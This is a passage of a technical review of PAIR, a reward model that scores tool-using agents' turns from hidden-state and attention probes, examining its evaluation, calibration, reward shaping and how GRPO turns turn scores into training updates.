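The matched design is a strength because the scored turn is identical in both versions, so only the prefix can explain a change in its score. Lowering every score equally would not have changed the AUROC, so the earlier mistakes must have affected some turns' scores more than others.

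The drop does not show what the hidden-state probes were tracking, however, because their training data contained no contaminated prefixes, and any unfamiliar text can make a probe less accurate. GTA also provides only 183 training records for a probe with 3,584 inputs, so the probe can easily pick up patterns that do not generalise. The attention probe has 112 inputs, which may partly explain its robustness. An AUROC requires both correct and incorrect turns, but Kim and colleagues do not explain where the incorrect scored turns came from.

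### A mistake without consequences

Only the rewritten turn changes in the record. For example, if GPT-4o-mini rewrites an order lookup to request the wrong order, the contaminated prefix still shows the database returning the right order and the agent continuing as if it had requested that one. In a real attempt, the database would have returned the wrong order, and later turns would have built on it.

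Leaving the later responses alone keeps the facts in the record the same, so the label of the scored turn should still hold. But the experiment then covers only isolated mistakes that the rest of the record contradicts. It doesn't show whether a mistake that spreads affects hidden states more or less.

The same issue affects the results on distance. Kim and colleagues grouped the contaminated records by how many turns back the mistake was. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes classified about 85–90% of turns correctly when the mistake was one turn back, and 60–68% when it was seven or more turns back. The attention probes' accuracy fell less steeply. On GTA, where the mistake was at most four turns back, distance had only a mild effect.

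Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's beliefs adjust to fit the mistake over the intervening turns. But those turns are unedited and continue from the correct version, so one might expect an old mistake to matter less.

Another possible explanation is the length of the record. A mistake can be seven turns back only in a record of eight turns, and long records may be harder to score even without a mistake. The longest distances are also rare. If the 200 ToolBench test records were spread evenly across lengths of three to eight turns, about 33 would have eight turns, and about five of those (one in seven) would have the mistake in the first turn. Scoring the clean versions of the same records, grouped by length, would separate the effect of distance from that of length.

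### Repair turns against plausible mistakes

Kim and colleagues then built a second test to find out which property the probes track. According to the main text, every test item starts with a contaminated prefix. Some items continue with a wrong turn that follows from the earlier mistake, and others with a correct turn that repairs it. A probe that tracks belief-consistency should rank the wrong turns higher and get an AUROC of 0.5 or less, while one that tracks grounded correctness should score well above 0.5.

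All three hidden-state probes scored at or below 0.5. The attention probe scored well above that, and the combined probe scored close to 0.5. Kim and colleagues conclude that using a hidden-state probe as a reward would penalise repairs and reinforce mistakes. Their reward model, PAIR, therefore uses attention to correct a hidden-state score.

The paper's appendix describes a different test, in which the wrong turns follow clean prefixes and only the right turns follow contaminated ones. The wrong turns in this test also do something pointless, such as repeating a lookup or asking an unnecessary question, rather than continuing an earlier mistake.

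This difference matters because, in the appendix's version, the state of the prefix gives away the label. A scorer could do perfectly or terribly without using the turn at all:

| What an idealised scorer responds to | AUROC if all prefixes are contaminated | AUROC in the appendix's version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the turn fits the prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the turn is right | 1 | 1 |
| Only the prefix, with lower scores after a mistake | 0.5 | 0 |
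| Only the prefix, with higher scores after a mistake | 0.5 | 1 |

If the appendix is accurate, the hidden-state probes may simply give lower scores after any contaminated prefix, while the attention probe may give higher ones. The unedited tool responses contradict the rewritten turn, which would make such prefixes easier to recognise.

Right and wrong turns may also differ in style. The generating model received the correct next action for a right turn and had to carry it out, but it could choose what mistake to make in a wrong turn. If right turns tended to be shorter, for example, the attention probe could use length to distinguish them from wrong ones, because the share of attention that stays within a turn depends partly on how long the turn is.

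If the main text describes the test correctly, the result is good evidence that hidden-state probes track belief-consistency on these benchmarks. If the appendix describes it correctly, the result is weak evidence both for that claim and for the claim that attention tracks correctness. A more informative test would place right and wrong turns after each kind of prefix and compare them separately for each kind. Even if a probe trained on clean examples failed that test, the hidden states could still contain information about correctness that a probe trained on more varied examples would detect.

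In both versions of the test, Kim and colleagues built a right and a wrong turn from each record, so each task, easy or hard, contributes equally to both labels. Most tests of probes lack this useful balance.

### Recognising easy tasks

A scorer can get a high AUROC without using anything the agent did. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9 would get a high AUROC from the task alone.

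Ten failures and ten successes make 100 failure-success pairs. The failure has the higher score in 81 pairs, and the success has the higher score in one. In the other 18, both attempts are at the same task and their scores tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within either task every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

The overall, or *pooled*, AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

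$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

$A_{\text{within}}$ covers pairs of attempts by the same agent at the same task, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ covers all other pairs. The weight $w$ is the share of same-agent, same-task pairs. It is 0.18 in the example but below 0.0007 in the large benchmarks Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, so a pooled AUROC on those benchmarks contains almost no information about whether a scorer can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

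Their largest collection has 80,036 coding attempts by three Llama-3 models. They compared knowledge of the failure rate on each task with predictors that used the agent's behaviour in its first few turns:

| Information available | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task, nothing about the attempt | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
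| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Published systems for predicting failure did no better early on than the predictors above, with most of their early within-task scores also between 0.50 and 0.55. The signal was much stronger for weak agents. In a collection with 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest.

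Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models, each with ten attempts at the same 500 coding tasks. After one to ten turns, the within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The hidden states did contain plenty of other information, including enough to identify a task's code repository almost perfectly. On the first model, three simple measures of the attempt's length scored higher than the best probe in the pooled comparison but stayed at 0.50 within tasks. The sample was large enough to make a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely for that model, but not to exclude a weaker signal.

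On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, as on coding tasks, the results of an agent's other attempts at a task predicted the result of the current attempt. The median AUROC on τ²-bench was 0.855.

The same thing happens in mathematics. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) closely reproduced a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. By the sixteenth token, the pooled AUROC was also close to chance. Bulut thinks the early hidden states still reflect the question, and therefore its difficulty, and that this fades as the solution proceeds. A probe trained on differences within problems reached an AUROC of at most 0.556, and most of its signal came from three problems.

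### Why this matters for GRPO

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it needs a probe that can distinguish better attempts from worse ones within a task, which pooled AUROC mostly doesn't measure. A probe that gives every attempt at a task the same score has no effect on training, even if it identifies easy tasks well.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in score into large advantages. Suppose a probe gives four attempts scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.007, produces advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These are as large as the advantages from a real difference between success and failure, even if the score differences are noise, in which case the update is noise too. Without the division, the advantages would be at most 0.01 in size and would do little harm.

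Kim and colleagues noticed during training that PAIR gave similar scores to attempts at the same task. A probe that mainly detects task difficulty would produce this pattern, but so would an accurate probe if the attempts were equally good.

A reward doesn't have to be highly accurate on every attempt to be useful for training. In one replay experiment, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping attempts early increased the number of solved tasks only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. But a single decision to stop can throw away a success, whereas training averages over many attempts, so a weaker signal could still help. Averaging reduces only random errors. If the reward consistently scored turns higher for fitting an earlier mistake, it would push every update in the same wrong direction.

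Kim and colleagues do not report how well PAIR separates right from wrong turns within a task. The low within-task scores above don't estimate this, because they measure how well a whole attempt's success can be predicted, whereas PAIR's labels describe single turns. Recognising a wrong order number may be much easier than predicting a failure twenty turns ahead.

But single turns have a similar problem. Some kinds of turn, such as first lookups, are right more often than others, such as final answers, so a probe could score well just by recognising the kind of turn. To rule this out, researchers would have to label the turns in several attempts at each task and compare right and wrong turns that serve the same purpose.

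## A reward model that corrects for earlier errors

PAIR, short for Prefix-Aware Internal Reward, uses both hidden states and attention weights. Kim and colleagues had found that hidden-state probes did better on prefixes without mistakes, while attention probes were more reliable after a mistake. Their reward model therefore computes a first score from the hidden state and then adjusts it using attention weights. Each stage is a logistic regression, a simple classifier.

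### The two stages

Stage 1 is a linear probe on the hidden state of the turn's last token:

$$s_{bc} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_1^\top \mathbf{h} + b_1)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state in the last layer, $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $b_1$ are the learned weights and constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The score's subscript stands for belief-consistency, which Kim and colleagues think the score measures.

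Stage 2 produces the final score:

$$s_{final} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_2^\top [\mathbf{a}; s_{bc}] + b_2)$$

The list $\mathbf{a}$ holds the same four statistics per head as the attention probe, but for every layer instead of only the last. The brackets mean that $s_{bc}$ is appended to this list. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so there are 4 × 28 × 28 = 3,136 attention inputs, plus one for $s_{bc}$. The weights $\mathbf{w}_2$ and the constant $b_2$ are again learned in training.

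### Three turns scored by hand

A toy version with two hidden-state numbers and two attention inputs is enough to follow the calculation. All the weights and inputs are invented:

$$s_{bc} = \sigma(2h_1 + h_2) \qquad s_{final} = \sigma(1.5a_1 + a_2 + 4s_{bc} - 2)$$

Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of attention that two heads put on the prefix, measured in standard deviations above or below the training average. The first turn is the order lookup in Yusuf Rossi's conversation, where the prefix is clean. The other two are alternatives for turn 8, after the agent has mistakenly planned to exchange the items separately. One continues the error by submitting the keyboard alone, and the other repairs it by asking about the second item first.

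| Turn | $h_1, h_2$ | $s_{bc}$ | $a_1, a_2$ | Attention term $1.5a_1 + a_2$ | $s_{final}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup, clean prefix | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.2, −0.3 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Keyboard alone, continues the error | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.88 | −1.6, −0.6 | −3.0 | 0.19 |
| Question about the second item, repair | −0.6, −0.2 | 0.20 | 1.2, 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.80 |

For the repair turn, Stage 1 computes 2 × (−0.6) − 0.2 = −1.4, and $\sigma(-1.4)$ is 0.20. The score is low because the question contradicts the plan. Stage 2 then computes 2.6 + 4 × 0.20 − 2, which is about 1.4, and $\sigma(1.4)$ is 0.80. The attention term reverses the ranking of the two alternatives.

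With these weights, Stage 1 contributes $4s_{bc} - 2$, which lies between −2 and +2. An attention term outside that range determines by itself whether the final score is above or below 0.5. A smaller term may or may not change the result. For example, the attention term must be below about −1.5 to bring the premature exchange's score below 0.5.

### What the correction can and cannot do

Kim and colleagues say Stage 2 learns to keep the first score on clean prefixes and to correct it on contaminated ones. However, nothing in the equation switches the correction on or off. The attention term is a weighted sum that does not depend on $s_{bc}$, so Stage 2 keeps the first score on clean prefixes only if this sum happens to stay about the same from one clean turn to the next.

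Detecting a mistake in the prefix would not be enough to favour repairs. If the attention term were −3 for both alternatives at turn 8, the premature exchange would still score 0.19 and the repair about 0.01. The repair could score higher only if the attention statistics differed between a turn that continues the error and one that repairs it.

The paper also describes this architecture in two incompatible ways. In discussing its results, it calls the hidden-state score a fixed base to which attention adds a correction. That design would be

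$$s_{final} = \sigma(\mathrm{logit}(s_{bc}) + \mathbf{w}_a^\top \mathbf{a} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_a$ holds the attention weights, and the logit function, $\log(s/(1-s))$, reverses $\sigma$. If the correction is zero, the final score equals $s_{bc}$ exactly. In the published Stage 2 equation, $s_{bc}$ is an ordinary input, and training decides how much weight it gets. The order lookup shows the difference: its attention term is zero, but its score still moves from 0.90 to 0.83.

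Kim and colleagues claim that the design "structurally" preserves performance on clean prefixes. This would be true of the fixed-base version when the correction is zero. The published equation preserves the ranking of clean turns if the attention term is constant and $s_{bc}$ has a positive weight, but it guarantees neither condition.

### Where the labels come from

Both stages need examples of correct and incorrect turns, which Kim and colleagues take from the matched clean and contaminated records of their earlier experiments. An example's label is 1 if its last turn is correct according to the benchmark's reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

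This is the only point at which PAIR's scores depend on a known solution. During reinforcement learning, the probes need only the agent's activations. A developer training a customer-service agent would still have to collect labelled customer-service turns first, or hope that probes trained on another kind of task also work on customer service.

Reference solutions are also an imperfect source of labels. Kim and colleagues note that several sequences of actions can achieve the same result on these benchmarks. In Rossi's task, the agent could look up the available keyboards before or after asking which kind he wants. If the labels followed the reference too closely, one of these orders would be marked wrong.

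Another weakness is that the labelled turn is always the last one in its record, but PAIR has to score every turn when it is used to train an agent. Opening turns have short prefixes and usually start a search, while last turns have long prefixes and often give an answer. The length of the prefix directly affects how attention divides between the prefix and the current turn. High accuracy on last turns is therefore weak evidence that PAIR scores early turns well, and those are the hardest turns to assign credit to.

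### Fitting the probes

Kim and colleagues first rescale every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fit Stage 1, compute $s_{bc}$ for all the training records, and fit Stage 2 on the attention statistics together with these scores. In both stages, they choose the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how badly the probe predicts the label of record $i$, and $\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. A small $C$ makes the penalty count for more. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.01, against a default of 1 in scikit-learn, a standard software library for such models. They chose strong regularisation because they have many inputs and few records.

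The penalty also helps explain why two stages might work better than one probe with all the inputs. Suppose 100 inputs carry the same signal. The probe can give each of them a weight of 0.01, for a combined weight of 1 and a penalty of only 0.005. A single input would need a weight of 1 to have the same effect, at a penalty of 0.5. The penalty therefore favors large groups of related inputs. In the combined probe from the contamination experiments, the hidden state supplied 3,584 inputs and attention only 112. PAIR instead compresses the hidden state into one number and adds attention statistics from every layer, so attention supplies most of the inputs. Its advantage over the combined probe may come as much from these proportions as from correcting a belief.

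Fitting takes about 30 seconds on a single CPU, excluding the earlier work of rewriting turns with GPT-4o-mini and running the agent's model over every record. Kim and colleagues report a training set of 1,600 labelled trajectories per benchmark. This is correct for ToolBench, which has 800 clean and 800 contaminated training records, but GTA has only 183 of each, or 366 in total. Stage 2 for GTA therefore has more than eight times as many inputs as training examples.

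Stage 2 also learns from scores that are more accurate than those it will receive on new records, because Stage 1 computes $s_{bc}$ for the same records it was fitted on. Stage 2 may therefore give $s_{bc}$ too much weight. The strong regularisation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The usual remedy is to split the records into parts and score each part with a probe fitted on the others.

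It is unclear which records Stage 1 learns from. According to the main text, it uses only clean data, but the training procedure in the appendix uses clean and contaminated records together. This affects what the first score measures. A mixed training set contains each turn twice, with the same label after a clean prefix and after a contaminated one, which trains the probe to ignore the mistake. In that case, "belief-consistency" would be a poor name for its output, and some of PAIR's robustness could come from Stage 1 rather than from attention.

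### Scoring a turn during training

Once fitted, both probes stay fixed while the agent learns. After each turn, the software takes the hidden state and the attention statistics from the computation that produced the turn and applies the two equations to them. Kim and colleagues found that this takes about 0.2 milliseconds per turn on one A6000 graphics card, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds for a single probe.

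These times cover only the arithmetic on the finished inputs. Collecting attention weights takes extra time because the fastest attention software avoids storing them, so the developer has to compute attention in a slower way. For a turn of 200 tokens after a prefix of 4,000, the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produce about 630 million weights on the prefix alone, which the developer can reduce to four statistics per head as they are computed. Hidden states are much easier to collect.

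The probes are also specific to one language model. Another model would have different hidden states and heads, so the developer would need to fit both stages again. Kim and colleagues report their main results only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and leave larger models and other attention designs to future work.

### Accuracy on single turns

Kim and colleagues tested PAIR against nine other scorers and report that it had the highest AUROC on both benchmarks, with 0.922 on GTA and 0.813 on ToolBench. The other scorers were three hidden-state probes, three probes that use attention, and three existing methods: *Lookback Lens*, the head-entropy method of Ostmeier and colleagues, and CoE-C, which tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

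Two of the competing methods resemble parts of PAIR. The last-token probe uses the same input as Stage 1, and the probe on attention from all layers resembles Stage 2 without $s_{bc}$. PAIR outperformed both, which suggests that each source adds information the other lacks. But in the contamination experiments, Kim and colleagues trained every probe on clean prefixes only. If they did the same here, PAIR was the only scorer trained on contaminated examples, and this alone could explain much of its lead. A fairer comparison would be with a single probe that has all of PAIR's inputs and is trained on the same mixture of records.

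The GTA result is also imprecise. The test set has 46 records, or 92 counting both versions. If half of the scored turns were wrong, the margin of error on the 0.92 would be about 0.06 in either direction, using a standard approximation. ToolBench has 200 test records, so its estimate is more reliable, but PAIR is less accurate there.

PAIR also did better than the hidden-state probes when the mistake was many turns back. On ToolBench, it classified about 80% of turns correctly when the mistake was seven or more turns back, though the test set probably contains only a few such records.

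### Calibration

A score of 0.8 is *calibrated* if about 80% of the turns that receive it are correct. Kim and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort turns into groups with similar scores, compare each group's average score with its share of correct turns, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{correct}(b) - \mathrm{score}(b)\big|$$

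Here $n_b$ is the number of turns in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If ten turns have an average score of 0.9 and seven of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.2.

PAIR was much better calibrated than the hidden-state probes, which tended to be overconfident. Its calibration was comparable to that of the other methods, and its error was not always the lowest. ECE is also hard to interpret on small test sets. With 92 GTA records in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated scorer with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

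Kim and colleagues care about calibration because overconfident scores cluster near 0 or 1, which leaves GRPO little difference to learn from. But good calibration does not ensure useful differences. A predictor that scores every attempt at a task with the task's success rate is perfectly calibrated, but GRPO can't learn from its scores because they are identical for every attempt.

### Which attention statistics matter

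Kim and colleagues refitted Stage 2 with every combination of the four statistics to find out which were necessary. On each benchmark, the best single statistic did almost as well as all four together. On GTA, the largest weight alone reached an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.910 for the full set. On ToolBench, the share on the prefix and the share within the turn each reached 0.822 alone, compared with 0.824 for the full set. The spread of the weights was the least useful single statistic, with an AUROC of 0.885 on GTA and 0.749 on ToolBench.

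Kim and colleagues conclude that where attention goes is more informative than how concentrated it is. The ToolBench results support this, but on GTA the largest weight, which measures concentration, did best.

The two attention shares also look like the same measurement. Every token a head can attend to is in either the prefix or the current turn, so the shares add up to 1. A linear probe can use either share equally well by changing the sign of its weight, which would explain why both reached exactly 0.822. Stage 2 then has three different statistics per head instead of four.

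The full set should be the same model as in the main comparison, but the scores differ (0.910 against 0.922 on GTA, and 0.824 against 0.813 on ToolBench). These gaps of about 0.01 are larger than the 0.002 between the full set and the best single statistic. The ablation is therefore precise enough to show that the spread is weak on ToolBench, but not to rank the stronger statistics.

### Errors missing from the training data

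Stage 2 learns from four types of artificial error, so it might recognise only those. Kim and colleagues tested this by training it on three types and measuring AUROC on the fourth. They compared the result with the full PAIR on the same test examples.

| Type left out | Incorrect turns in the test | AUROC without it | AUROC of full PAIR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 54 | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.020 |
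| Misread observation | 52 | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.007 |
| Tool misuse | 22 | 0.851 | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| Stale memory | 10 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.018 |

In a harder version, they left out two error types at a time. The largest drop was 0.032, from 0.881 to 0.848, when they left out tool misuse and stale memory. PAIR evidently does not need to have seen each type of error to score the turns that follow it.

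The small samples make the last two rows uncertain. With ten incorrect turns, each one accounts for a tenth of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC, so moving one from the lowest score to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.1, several times the reported loss.

The number of incorrect turns ranges from 10 to 54 across the four error types. This is puzzling, because Kim and colleagues used the types about equally often and left the scored turn unchanged, so the counts should be similar. They should also be similar if every contaminated record was labelled incorrect. The type of error therefore seems to have influenced either the labels or the choice of test records. If the labels partly reflect the altered prefix, PAIR's AUROC partly measures how well it detects altered prefixes rather than how well it judges the turn.

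The missing types also have features in common with the other types. GPT-4o-mini wrote all four, following instructions that asked for subtle and plausible mistakes, and the rest of each record continues as if nothing had changed. Stage 2 could learn to recognise this mismatch from any three types and then detect it in the fourth. If Stage 1 was trained on mixed data, as the appendix describes, that data may also have included the type missing from Stage 2. Testing on an agent's own mistakes would be more demanding.

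## Turning a turn's score into a training update

PAIR gives each turn a score between 0 and 1. To train the agent, GRPO converts these scores into advantages, which depend on how the scores differ across attempts at the same task. Even accurate scores can therefore make a poor reward if they barely differ, or if training combines them badly.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how quickly a 2.8-billion-parameter language model improved when trained with several reward models. They used a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. One of the reward models they compared was a modified copy of it that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores.

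The flattened copy had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. Another reward model ranked only 66% of the agent's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The flattened copy raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the agent's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the flattened copy. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

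Razin and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold.

### When GRPO divides by the spread

In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which can turn small, noisy differences into large advantages, as in the earlier example of scores between 0.79 and 0.81.

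This is a bigger problem for a probe's scores than for 0/1 outcomes. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a group of $G$ attempts with $k$ successes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For eight attempts, that is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all succeed or all fail. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore favour one mixed group over another by a factor of at most 1.51, a bound that *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) also derives. A probe's fractional scores can have a standard deviation close to zero, so the factor has no such limit.

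The practical effect of the division varies. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing it improved the quality and variety of the model's answers in an experiment with a learned, fractional reward. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes some failures in training image generators to an "illusory advantage", where the division magnifies tiny differences between similar images. In *Many Right Answers*, which covers recommendation systems, one run with fractional rewards diverged, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled for length.

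Kim and colleagues say that PAIR's scores become more similar during training and that this weakens the advantages. That would be true if the advantages were not divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They mention normalising advantages but don't give the formula. If they do divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would become noisier instead of weaker, and would disappear only once the scores tied exactly.

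### Softening extreme scores

Scores can also tie because they all approach 0 or 1, which is called *saturation*. Kim and colleagues first soften each score $s_k$, the output of PAIR's two stages for turn $k$:

$$\tilde{s}_k = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\sigma\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{logit}(s_k)\big),\ 0.05,\ 0.95\Big)$$

Dividing the logit by a *temperature* of 2 pulls every score towards 0.5. A score of 0.8, for example, becomes 0.67. Differences between moderate scores shrink by about half, but differences between extreme scores grow. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 become 0.875 and 0.909, which are more than three times as far apart.

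The clip then raises anything below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowers anything above 0.95 to 0.95. Because of the temperature, it affects only raw scores below about 0.003 or above about 0.997. The clip can remove the variance within a group, although Kim and colleagues say it guarantees some. For example, raw scores of 0.998, 0.999 and 0.9999 all become exactly 0.95. The clip does guarantee a finite logit, so the next step can still change the reward.

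### Comparing a turn with earlier turns

Kim and colleagues then add a *momentum* term, which compares the turn's softened score with the average of all earlier turns in the same attempt:

$$r_k = \sigma\Big(\mathrm{logit}(\tilde{s}_k) + 5\,(\tilde{s}_k - \bar{s}_{<k})\Big), \qquad \bar{s}_{<k} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\tilde{s}_j$$

The first turn has nothing to be compared with, so its reward is its softened score. Suppose an attempt has three turns with raw scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8:

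| Turn | Raw score | Softened score | Average of earlier turns | Momentum term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.551 | none | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.449 | 0.551 | −0.51 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.500 | +0.83 | 0.82 |

For turn 3, the softened score is 0.167 above the earlier average, and five times this is 0.83. The logit of 0.667 is 0.69. Adding the two gives 1.53, and $\sigma(1.53)$ is 0.82.

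The momentum term mainly amplifies changes within an attempt. Around a score of 0.5, it makes a small change 2.25 times as large, but the temperature has already halved that change, so the reward moves only slightly more than the raw score. The momentum term doesn't amplify steady differences between attempts. If one attempt scores 0.8 on every turn and another scores 0.6, the term is zero for both, and they receive 0.67 and 0.55 per turn. The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12.

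When Kim and colleagues used this reward instead of PAIR's raw scores, success rose from 0.230 to 0.249 on GTA and from 0.415 to 0.450 on ToolBench. The GTA gain is about one of the 53 tasks they scored, so the ToolBench result is better evidence. They changed the temperature, the clip and the momentum term together, so the comparison doesn't show that momentum caused the gains.

### Consequences that come later

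A turn's reward depends only on the turn and its prefix. PAIR computes the score from the agent's output, before the tool responds. When Yusuf Rossi's agent submits an exchange for the keyboard alone, the reward for that turn is fixed before the database rejects the thermostat exchange.

An early turn whose value appears later therefore gets credit only if it already looks correct. For example, asking Rossi whether he wants to exchange anything else may look like a needless delay, even though it lets the agent put both items into one call.

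The score also measures whether a turn is correct, not how much it changes the expected result. Looking up a customer's details may almost always succeed and receive a high score every time. A less obvious choice that makes a likely failure into a likely success could receive the same score, even though its effect is far greater. The advantage defined earlier, $Q(p_k, y_k) - V(p_k)$, would be larger for the second turn.

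An outcome reward could correct some of these errors, but Kim and colleagues' reward equation has no outcome term. If every turn in a failed attempt looks right, every turn still gets a high reward.

### Adding rewards across turns

Some information about later turns can still reach earlier ones, depending on how training combines the rewards. Kim and colleagues attach each reward to the last token of its turn but do not state how they turn these rewards into advantages. They may give each turn only its own reward, standardised over the group. Or they may use the method in *DeepSeekMath*, which standardises the rewards of all steps in the group and then gives each step the sum of its own standardised reward and all later ones.

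The two methods can disagree about the sign. Suppose a group consists of the attempt above and a second one with the same raw scores in reverse order:

| Attempt | Turn | Raw score | Reward | Own reward only, standardised | Sum from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.69 |
| Improving | 2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.95 | +0.55 |
| Improving | 3 | 0.8 | 0.82 | +1.50 | +1.50 |
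| Declining | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 | +0.73 | −0.69 |
| Declining | 2 | 0.4 | 0.22 | −1.52 | −1.42 |
| Declining | 3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

With sums, the weak second turn of the improving attempt gets positive credit because a good turn follows it. This is right only if the second turn made the third possible. The declining attempt has the better opening but gets negative credit for it. Without the momentum term, the two openings would tie, because both attempts contain the same three scores.

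Summing the rewards can even give an attempt with a weak opening a higher total than one that is strong throughout. An attempt with raw scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 receives rewards of 0.45, 0.86 and 0.77, which total 2.08. An attempt that scores 0.8 on all three turns receives 0.67 each time, for a total of 2.00. The weak opening reduces the first reward by 0.22, but it also lowers the running average, which raises the two later rewards by 0.30 together. A mistake in the middle doesn't raise the total in the same way, because the momentum term penalises it immediately.

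Sums can also favour longer attempts, since every reward is positive. Six turns with a reward of 0.6 each add up to 3.6, while three turns with a reward of 0.8 each add up to 2.4. *DeepSeekMath* standardises the rewards before summing them, so below-average turns lower the total. But an attempt can still end with a higher total by adding above-average turns or by stopping before it adds more below-average ones.

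These effects follow from the arithmetic if training sums the rewards, but Kim and colleagues do not report seeing them. A weak opening may also make good later turns harder to achieve. Neither incentive arises if each turn keeps only its own reward.

*T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, reports a related problem. Its reward grows with the number of automatic checks an attempt passes. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control, though this did not happen in a later run with a 122-billion-parameter model. Because the reward arrives at the end of the attempt, the result is evidence about rewarding quantity, not about summing turn scores.

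Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from mathematics in *Stop Summation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with a separate network that scored each step. When they summed the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Steps that planned a solution scored higher than steps that carried it out, so summing the scores had favoured planning.

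They fixed this by crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onwards, and giving no credit to steps after the worst one. Good steps then can't make up for a bad one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this version averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on final answers alone. Applying it to PAIR would require shifting the scores so that bad turns are negative. Otherwise, the worst turn would get a small positive reward, and the turns after it would get nothing.

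Cheng and colleagues also found a bias towards short solutions. In one version, they subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from every step. A solution with more steps had this average subtracted more times, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

Averaging the scores within an attempt avoids rewarding length directly. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds this average to the outcome reward. However, the result is again a single number for the whole attempt, so individual turns cannot receive different credit.

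*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) is more cautious and uses turn scores only to divide up the outcome advantage. It multiplies that advantage by positive weights that average 1 within each attempt. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58, a good lookup might get −0.4 and a bad exchange −0.8. Padding an attempt with extra turns brings no benefit because it cannot raise the average advantage. But the good lookup still gets negative credit, and tied groups, where every advantage is zero, still produce no update. In one run described in *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with zero advantage under an outcome reward rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

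### Settings that keep training stable

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Updates | 500 |
| Tasks per update | 1 |
| Attempts per task | 4 |
| Maximum turns per attempt | 10 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
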